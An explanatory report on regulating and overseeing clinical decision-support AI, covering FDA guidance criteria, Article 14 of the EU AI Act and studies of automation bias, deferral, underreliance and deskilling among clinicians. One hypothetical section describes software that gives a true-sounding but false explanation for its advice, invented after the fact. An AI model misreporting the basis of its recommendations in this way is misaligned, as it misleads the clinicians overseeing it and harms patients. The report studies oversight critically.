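A third example is software that advises on follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has enough time to review its advice. The software still fails because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. The large training set does not help her judge whether the advice fits her patient.

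The 2026 guidance asks developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and to avoid overloading the reader. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) treats this stronger emphasis on usability as one of the main changes. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome it because they considered the disclosures the FDA seemed to want in 2022 virtually impossible to provide. The new guidance also lets companies describe secret algorithms in more general terms. For a doctor with eight minutes per patient, a short summary is better than a 40-page report, provided it includes important limitations, such as that only 30 of the test patients were over 80.

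None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy, and they concern the software's purpose, not what doctors do with it. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice, but no regulator checks this before exempt software goes on sale. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether doctors can do the review that replaces the regulator's.

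### Urgent decisions and automation bias

In 2022 the FDA treated software that supports urgent decisions as failing mainly the third criterion. It now discusses such software mostly under the fourth, reasoning that a practitioner in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Arnold & Porter says the FDA no longer automatically excludes urgent software, but that is true only of the main discussion of the third criterion. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device, and the FDA's examples still list it as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

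The FDA's non-enforcement policy can cover software that predicts a patient's general risk of future heart trouble, but not software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA gives no cut-off between the two, so it remains unclear how urgent a prediction can be before the policy no longer applies.

The reason for the rule is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice or to do nothing when it gives none. The FDA believes that urgency makes this bias stronger. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the experiments with clinicians in the next section are a better test of the claim.

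Regulating urgent tools does harm if it delays good ones. CPSA cites a study at a Toronto hospital in which deaths on an internal medicine ward fell by 26% with CHARTwatch, an early-warning system for patients who are getting worse. In the United States, such an alarm would count as a medical device, so its developer would have to satisfy the FDA. That makes sense when a doctor has little chance of catching the software's mistakes at the bedside.

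### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union requires human oversight in addition to other regulation, and having that oversight does not exempt a system from the other rules. Its AI Act places duties on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, such as the hospitals that use it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the oversight rule for high-risk systems.

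Under paragraph 1, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight would not be effective if, for example, it relied on a button that nobody had time to press.

The purpose of human oversight, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. This applies to both intended use and foreseeable misuse. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, guidance from the EU's medical device group likewise expects manufacturers to remove risks through safe design first, and to treat human oversight as one part of risk management.

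Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a program that reads CT scans, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the scan before the software's finding, and the hospital's measure might be a minimum reading time.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the people who oversee it to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

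- (a) understand its abilities and limits and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- (c) interpret its output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

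The stop button is useful for software that books operations or adjusts a drug pump, but it doesn't help a doctor who has already believed a wrong diagnosis. For most decision support, (a), (c) and (d) matter more. The right to override in (d) is of little use without the understanding in (a) and (c), because a doctor who cannot tell when the software is wrong has no reason to override it.

Point (b) is the weakest. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that users trust accurate systems more and therefore detect fewer failures, which makes better systems harder to supervise. It also says that Article 14 ignores this problem. The adopted text does name automation bias, but it requires only that people be able to stay aware of it, and awareness may not prevent it.

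Paragraph 5 concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no such rule for medical decisions.

### When Article 14 will apply to medical devices

Article 14 does not bind the makers of medical devices until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set this date for AI systems that are high-risk because they fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices in this group and gives their previous date as 2 August 2027. The date of 2 December 2027 in some summaries applies to a separate list of uses, such as hiring and education.

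Not all medical software is high-risk. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices are high-risk if they must be assessed before sale by an independent organisation called a notified body.

Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. They also kept an exemption for older products. If a company has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which may affect some public hospitals. Other hospitals could still be using software in 2032 that was not designed to meet Article 14.

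The European Parliament and Council also allowed the Commission to limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. Device makers may therefore end up meeting part of Article 14 through the medical device rules.

### Ten seconds per case

A hospital asks a radiologist to approve the software's report on each of 340 flagged scans. At three minutes per scan, the work would take 17 hours. The hospital allows ten seconds per scan, so she finishes in under an hour.

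On paper, this is the strictest of the three arrangements. Whether it counts as oversight depends on what she has to check. Ten seconds may be enough to notice that the report names the wrong leg, but not to search an abdominal scan for a small perforation.

The American test could miss the problem. In the FDA's examples of exempt software, the intended user is expected to have enough time, and a developer could design for that in good faith before a hospital cut the time to ten seconds. Software that reads scans counts as a device anyway, but the same could happen with treatment advice based on written records. Article 14 fits better because its measures must suit the context of use and the provider can specify a minimum reading time. In AMIA's terms, the failure is in the governance loop, and the radiologist cannot fix it by trying harder.

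A hospital can test whether a reviewer catches the software's mistakes by adding, say, 50 old scans with deliberately wrong reports to her queue. If she corrects 45 of them, she is overseeing the software even if she works quickly, but if she corrects only five, her approval is mostly a formality. The hospital should also count how many correct reports she changes, since a reviewer who rejected every report would catch all 50 mistakes.

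### A model whose reasons nobody can inspect

CPSA calls an AI system a "black box" if its decision-making is opaque or hard to interpret. Suppose such a system estimates that a patient has a 31% chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant. The doctor can't follow the calculation or check the estimate with a scan or examination.

She can still check that the inputs are correct and that the developer tested the model on patients like hers and found it well calibrated. Doctors use many laboratory tests this way, without being able to reproduce the chemistry. She is reviewing the model's record rather than its reasoning, which works only if the record is good. If the developer tested the model on just 20 transplant patients, the doctor can refuse to use the number but has no real way to check it.

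The law does not settle how much of a tool's reasoning the doctor must be able to see. The FDA accepts a general description of an AI method, but its mammogram example fails partly because the doctor cannot learn which factors influenced the advice. Article 14 requires that she can interpret the output correctly, but not that she can trace how the model produced it.

The first American criterion also means that software that reads scans is always a device, even though a radiologist can compare its reading with the scan itself. The FDA's examples of products it does not intend to regulate include software that estimates one-year survival after a lung transplant, provided it uses no images or genomic data, although that estimate is much harder to check. The FDA notes that it has regulated image software as devices for many years, so the distinction partly reflects history as well as how easily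 a doctor can check the result.

### An explanation that is plausible but false

Software advises against a blood thinner for a woman with atrial fibrillation, citing her reduced kidney function. Her doctor checks the blood test, confirms that her kidney function is reduced, and agrees. But the software would have given the same advice if her kidneys had been healthy. It had learned that patients on her ward seldom receive the drug, and it generated the explanation about her kidneys afterwards.

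If the software had invented a guideline, the doctor could have caught it by looking it up. CPSA counts any misleading medical content from a model as a hallucination and expects physicians to check for it. The error in this explanation is harder to catch because the medical fact is true and only the stated causal link is false.

The doctor can partly protect herself by judging the explanation as an argument. If the kidney result is a good enough reason to withhold the drug, the advice is sound however the software arrived at it. If the result only calls for a lower dose or a different blood thinner, the argument fails, and she can reject it without knowing anything about the ward.

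The developer can test the explanation by running the case again with a normal kidney result. If the software still advises against the drug, and has given no other reason that would justify this, kidney function was not the basis for its advice. In that case, the doctor reviewed a reason that had no effect on the recommendation, which is not the independent review the fourth criterion describes.

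## How practitioners respond to wrong advice and to deferral

The doctor who accepted the false explanation about kidney function had checked the blood test and found no reason to object. Human oversight depends on people catching such errors, but AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

A veterinarian shows automation bias, or relies on the software too much, when she operates on a healthy dog because the software flagged its X-ray, or sends an obstructed dog home because no flag appeared. If she rejects a correct flag because she distrusts software, she relies on it too little. If she dismisses the flag unread because the last eleven were false, she has alert fatigue. And if the software has found obstructions for her for so long that she now misses them without it, she has lost skill. Reducing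 one of these problems can worsen another. For example, a clinic that urges its staff to distrust the software may reduce automation bias but cause them to ignore more correct flags.

### Wrong advice about patients who cannot breathe

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice and to deferral. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of them in hospital medicine, and gave each nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Pneumonia called for antibiotics, heart failure for diuretics and COPD for steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

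The clinicians judged the first three cases without software. In the other six, the software scored each disease from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely), and in three of these it had probably scored a disease wrongly. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores the researchers had marked as harmful. Before going on, these clinicians had to confirm that the message meant the software might or might not have rated the disease as likely, and that they should decide for themselves.

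The table covers only the diseases whose scores the researchers had marked as harmful.

| | No software | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice made clinicians significantly less accurate and increased both kinds of error. That fits automation bias, but it does not prove that they should have relied on the software less. If a tool is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, a doctor who always follows the tool will repeat all its mistakes but make 10 errors per 100 patients instead of 30. To know whether people trust a tool too much, researchers also have to count the cases it gets right. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately used many cases with errors, so their accuracy figures do not estimate how the software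 would affect an ordinary ward.

The results for deferral are harder to excuse, because a clinician who gets no advice about a disease from the software should do at least as well as they would without it.

### What happened when the model deferred

Withholding the wrong scores brought unneeded treatments back down to about the level without software. It did not reduce missed treatments, which stayed at 42%, significantly above the 31% without software. Overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without software, but that difference was not statistically significant.

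Compared with showing clinicians the wrong advice, deferral in the study prevented many unneeded treatments and left the number of missed ones almost unchanged. Tang and Chen's reading of the study, that deferral moves errors without removing them, is therefore too harsh if the alternative is wrong advice. But compared with having no software, deferral had no benefit on these decisions and led clinicians to miss more treatments. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for patients with respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

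This affects the deferral threshold, which is set by comparing the tool's error rate with the practitioner's. Developers usually measure practitioners working without software and assume that they will perform equally well when the software defers. In this experiment, that assumption would have put the rate of missed treatments at 31%, but the actual rate was 42%. If each missed treatment does 100 units of harm, the calculation underestimates the expected harm by 11 units for every patient who needs treatment.

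The effect seemed to depend on experience with AI. Among the 181 clinicians who had not used such a tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without software to 43% when it deferred. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to 61%, the same as without software. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that experienced users may understand AI's weaknesses better.

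The evidence for that is weak. The researchers recruited too few people to compare the groups formally, and the uncertainty ranges around the 37% and 43% overlap widely. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians. It may not have had much experience, since only four of the 78 said they used a tool for at least half their patients. A hospital could not safely conclude that a few months of use would solve the problem.

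The study is also limited because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. They included some correct scores, about 11% of those withheld, to imitate an imperfect tool, but they still chose far more accurately than a real tool could. Tang and Chen report that medical models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. A real tool would therefore show some wrong scores, and clinicians might trust those more because they expect the tool to withhold doubtful ones.

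Written cases leave out much of hospital work. The clinicians had no patient to examine and could not try a diuretic to see whether breathing improved. They spent about 20 minutes on the survey, for a $50 gift card. On a ward they might take more care, or be busier and check less. Everyone also judged the cases without software first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase in missed treatments, but not why the group that saw wrong advice chose more unneeded treatments than the group that did not.

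One trial with real patients gives some reason to think that written cases overstate the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not, and reports no detectable difference overall or in diagnosis, test ordering and treatment plans. But the trial did not plant errors to see whether doctors would catch them, and doctors can rely on advice without copying it into their notes.

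### Why silence can reassure

Suppose the software analyzes the Labrador's X-ray and displays "inflamed stomach: likely" and "obstruction: the model defers to you". The veterinarian now has one diagnosis that explains the vomiting and no prediction about the dangerous one, so she may settle for inflamed stomach. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in their experiment, because diagnoses displayed on a screen come to mind more easily. They also suspect that some clinicians took deferral to mean that the disease was absent, even after confirming that it did not mean this.

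In many products, a blank can mean that the software checked and found nothing, that it was too uncertain to answer, or that it does not check for the condition at all, as with the spine in RapidRead. Only the first gives the veterinarian any reason to worry less. At the invented general practice, a dog without a flag has a 99.7% chance of being free of obstruction, so its veterinarians would be right to feel reassured, but not if the software also leaves a blank when it cannot read the film.

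*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harm it can do in breast screening when software fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms, then read them again six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen the mammograms so that the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked areas on the mammograms of 14 women who did not have cancer.

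The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the software missed fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they fixated on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47. The full paper was published in *Radiology* in July. Hall (2026) covers it in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* and warns that a "clean" AI result may be the riskiest.

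When the software marked something on a normal mammogram, readers wrongly suspected cancer less often than when they worked alone, and their specificity on those mammograms rose from 21% to 39%. The software's low scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. The software marked three areas but gave them scores of 10% to 35%, and with its help two readers still suspected cancer.

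Hall's conclusion that radiologists handle false alarms well is generous, since a specificity of 39% means they were still wrong on about six in ten of these cases. The rise in specificity and the drop in sensitivity could also have occurred if the readers had become less willing to suspect cancer in the second round. They always read without software first, so the study can't fully rule this out. The drop in sensitivity is large, but with only ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the estimate is rough.

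The 39% also applies only to cancers that the software misses, so a tool can make its own misses harder for people to catch and still improve results on average. If the software misses 10 of 100 cancers, readers would find about seven of those 10 on their own and about four with the software. The software would still help overall if it led them to find at least four extra cancers among the other 90. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, were more accurate on average with software. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial also found more cancers when they used software.

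Agreement from the software can also reassure practitioners. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who rated mammograms and then saw the software's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the software more than their first judgement. The paper describes this as possible "passive reassurance", because their confidence may have risen without a second look at the image.

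None of these studies varied how much time people had, so they do not test the FDA's belief that urgency strengthens automation bias. They do show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians even when there is no emergency. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check. A deadline would presumably make checking harder, which gives the FDA's view some indirect support.

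### Training and seniority

One possible remedy is to teach doctors how AI goes wrong. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

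*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These scores are averages over six cases, and the flawed recommendations appeared in three of them. If the errors affected only those three cases, the gap on them was about 28 points.

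Training therefore did not prevent the physicians from following bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the flawed advice pushed physicians below their usual standard or only deprived them of the help that the other group received.

Seniority seems to protect against some errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the software but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

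The British mammogram readers were experienced too, yet they missed far more cancers when the software did not flag them. A false alarm gives an expert a specific spot to examine and reject, but when the software misses a cancer, she has to search the whole image for something she has less reason to expect. Senior staff may therefore be a better safeguard against needless treatment than against missed disease.

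### Relying too little

Other experiments have found clinicians ignoring good advice. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) surveyed 372 Danish primary care doctors about invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection, received a test result and estimated it again. Some were told the result came from a dipstick, a strip that reacts to white blood cells in urine, and others that it came from an AI tool that used the patient's medical records. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%, so the doctors should have given them equal weight.

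On average, doctors changed their estimate by about 18 percentage points after a dipstick result but by only 11 after an AI result, or 41% less. About a third of those with the AI tool barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

The problem was mainly with negative results. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, the correct estimate after a positive result is

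0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%,

and after a negative result it is

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%.

A negative result should therefore change the doctor's mind more than a positive one. The table compares these figures with those implied by the doctors' average reactions, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Chance of infection, starting from 50% | Correct | After dipstick | After AI |
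|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Danish doctors learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, and they applied that rule easily. They had no such rule for the AI tool and treated its positive and negative results as equally informative, although they knew its sensitivity and specificity. As a result, doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative result from the AI tool than after a negative dipstick.

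The doctors who ignored the tool tended to say they distrusted it or could not see how it worked. Some caution is reasonable, because they had never used the tool, whereas most of them knew from experience how often a dipstick is right. But the researchers had asked them to assume the tool was clinically approved, and the doctors who ignored it did not prescribe noticeably better or worse in their own practices.

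In breast screening, readers relied too heavily on the absence of a software mark, while the Danish doctors gave too little weight to an explicit "negative". Differences between the tasks may explain this. A radiologist has to search an image, and the software's marks can influence where she looks and when she stops. The Danish doctors had already read the whole case and committed to a number. They also had a familiar reason to treat, since a missed infection can become dangerous. How much people rely on a tool seems to depend on the task as well as their attitude to AI, so a hospital cannot assume a result from one department will hold in another.

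In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The AI predictions did not help on average, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

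The radiologists' estimates moved towards the software's predictions, but they gave the software too little weight compared with their own judgement and treated the two as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks pneumonia is 70% likely, and the software also estimates 70%. If the two estimates were independent and the starting chance was even, the combined probability would be about 84%. If both are based on the same shadow, it should stay near 70%. The Danish doctors made a similar mistake. When they saw a positive dipstick beside an AI result that already took it into account, they prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often as when they saw the AI result alone.

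AI predictions improved the radiologists' performance when the software was very confident and worsened it when the software was uncertain. That supports hiding uncertain predictions, but the hospital experiment shows that a message about a hidden prediction can also cause errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the software alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Sun and colleagues found that a router did best when it could also send a case to a radiologist together with the software's advice. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion is better supported because they observed real reactions, whereas Sun and colleagues tested their router partly on simulated ones.

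Language models may lose some of their value in the same way. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now old, but a better model would not help a doctor who disregards it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more recent work suggesting that the benefits are larger when doctors have had AI training or work with the model in a structured way. Training may therefore help doctors use good advice, even though it failed to protect the doctors in Pakistan from bad advice.

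People can also be more willing to contradict software than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists' second opinions after a human first reader and after an AI one. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%).

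### Tiring of alerts

A doctor with alert fatigue has stopped reading warnings because she has seen too many useless ones, though she may have nothing against the software itself. Alert fatigue usually comes from prescribing software.

A high rate of dismissed warnings does not by itself show fatigue. At the invented general practice, the software flags 214 dogs, of which 18 have an obstruction. A veterinarian who checks every flag and makes no mistakes will dismiss 196 of them, or 92%. If she instead dismisses 196 at random, she will miss 16 or 17 of the 18 obstructions on average. The dismissal rate in the clinic's records would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the clinic needs to find out how many of the dismissed flags were right, either by following up the dogs or by having someone else review a sample of the films.

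Short experiments are poorly suited to studying fatigue, because a clinician who judges six or nine cases has little time to get tired of warnings. Extra prompts did lengthen reading in the mammography study. AuntMinnie reports that reading took 25 seconds when the software marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas. The researchers want vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding prompts. That requires a more accurate program, because lowering a given program's threshold for marking an area catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

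Deferral can cause fatigue too. The 1% threshold for handing over risky prescription renewals holds only if the physician always gets them right. But a physician who has approved 98 harmless renewals in a row may barely read the next one. If she catches only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 2%. Utah's officials welcome overcaution in a new system, but overcaution works only while the physicians stay attentive.

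### Losing skill

Most of the evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths, such as adenomas, that could become cancer. Software can mark these growths on the screen. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics that had started using it. Before the clinics had the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 22.4%, according to Sánchez.

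The study compared two periods, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors might have missed more growths even without the software.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

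| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was turned off, they did no better or worse than at the start, once the researchers accounted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

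The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors through all three stages and is the stronger of the two studies, but it does not rule out some loss. Its uncertainty range for all 13 doctors includes a fall of about four percentage points, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the software's largest gain was in adenomas of 5 mm or less, so doctors could have become worse at finding small growths without the Norwegian results showing it. The effect of ten years of use also cannot be determined from a stage of about 100 to 300 colonoscopies per doctor.

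Clinicians worry about losing skills to AI more than the evidence so far warrants. In a 2026 survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, says there is little evidence yet of widespread loss. Even a small loss would matter when a tool defers to clinicians, because the deferred cases are the ones hardest for the tool.

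### Design changes that researchers have tested

The most promising result comes from a second trial by the group in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, a red, amber or green light and an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

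The trial tested the cues together, so it cannot show whether the lights or the general accuracy figure made the difference. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to spot. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and give the answer a green light. A hospital should test the lights on real mistakes before relying on them.

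In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding wrong advice prevented unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed some needed ones. The researchers suggest that formal training could reduce these omissions by teaching clinicians to keep considering a disease when the software defers. A screen could also ask clinicians to record a decision on each deferred disease before closing the case, though the participants already had to do this and still missed treatments.

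*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Strong and colleagues had better results when the software gave arguments both for and against a finding, but their participants were not specialists and answered each question before seeing any arguments.

Answering before seeing the software's advice may help clinicians, because it gives them an opinion to compare with the software's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends that radiologists read each image unaided and write down their impression before they see the AI result. The six-radiologist study it covers did not test that workflow. The Danish doctors did record an estimate first, and many then gave the AI result too little weight, so the step that protects against bad advice could also make good advice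 easier to ignore. Recording an impression first would also take up much of the time the software is meant to save.

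## The argument for leaving the decision with the practitioner

Doctors sometimes follow a tool's wrong advice, ignore its good advice, and miss treatments when it leaves the decision to them. Even so, 99% of physicians surveyed by Sermo, an online physician network, said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

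A survey of doctors about doctors' authority does not settle much, but there is a serious argument behind their view:

1. Tools make errors that they cannot detect.
2. The practitioner knows things that the tool does not.
3. The practitioner can catch the tool's errors in time.
4. Patients and the owners of animals have a claim to a decision by someone who can weigh their values and answer for the result.
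5. So the practitioner should decide when the evidence is thin or the stakes are high.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims that research could disprove, while premise 4 is a moral claim that could hold even if the tool were more accurate than any doctor.

Premise 3 matters more for some tool designs than for others. If the obstruction software gives no answer and leaves the Labrador's film to the veterinarian, she has no software error to catch and only needs to decide well on her own. If the software recommends surgery, the dog's safety depends on whether she would notice if the recommendation were wrong.

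### Errors that a tool cannot detect

The law professor Nicholson Price describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at other hospitals. It had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Software like this can't detect the problem because its confidence score comes from the same features as its answer. A misleading feature can therefore produce a wrong answer with a high confidence score.

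A decision-support tool might not refer a case to a practitioner even when its output is uncertain. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's independent data protection authority, considers it a common mistake to believe that an automated system will hand control to a person in unusual situations. Unless developers build in a way to do that, the system may go ahead despite the uncertainty. The report's medical example is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which gave British patients advice around the clock and, by the EDPS's account, failed to recognise some heart attacks.

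One objection to Premise 1 is that people also make errors they cannot detect. A radiologist who overlooks a shadow does not know she has overlooked it. The premise is therefore a reason to prefer her to the software only if her errors are rarer, less harmful or at least different.

Practitioners and software often make different errors. A tired radiologist misreads some of one night's films, while software that has learned the wrong feature can misread similar films at every hospital that uses it. If the two tend to fail on different films, each can correct some of the other's mistakes. This is a good reason to check the software independently, but the practitioner does not have to do the checking. A hospital that compared the software's answers with patients' final diagnoses would probably find such a fault sooner than a doctor who saw one film at a time.

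### What the practitioner knows

The veterinarian can feel whether the Labrador's abdomen is tense. She may notice that the owner hesitates when she asks about missing toys, or remember that this dog has swallowed a sock before. The X-ray shows none of this. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a review that uses diabetes as its main example, similarly argues that AI cannot yet replace clinicians because they interpret data, stay aware of the situation around the patient and draw on their own experience.

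A less convincing version of premise 2 is that the practitioner reasons better from the same facts. A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and announced as *Building Medical Superintelligence*, is strong evidence against this version. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that act as a medical panel. It starts from a patient's complaint, asks questions, orders tests and names a diagnosis. Generalist physicians worked through the same cases and could look things up. IBTimes UK reports the results in *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

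| | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical cases from an emergency department | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Most of this ability comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, and Microsoft's panel added only about four points, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. Inc. Russia reports that the panel helped the newer GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, but that on the emergency cases GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit from a general-purpose model.

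UA.News points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as those in the journal, and Microsoft compared its system with neither. The 36% is therefore a poor guide to what such a patient could expect from a good hospital. The objection is weaker for the emergency results, because emergency patients often see a generalist working alone.

In the simulation, the physicians and the AI received their information in writing, and neither examined a patient. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the program supplying the information could make up an answer when the record did not contain one. The emergency cases excluded patients who went home, went straight to intensive care, had no identifiable complaint, or never received a final diagnosis. The study scored diagnoses but did not measure treatment safety or patient outcomes.

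The diagnoses used to score the AI and the physicians are also uncertain. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the diagnosis in 13 of them, or 18%. They may have picked doubtful records to review. But if the unreviewed diagnoses are wrong nearly as often, the AI got credit for matching some mistakes, and some of the physicians' answers that were marked wrong may have been right.

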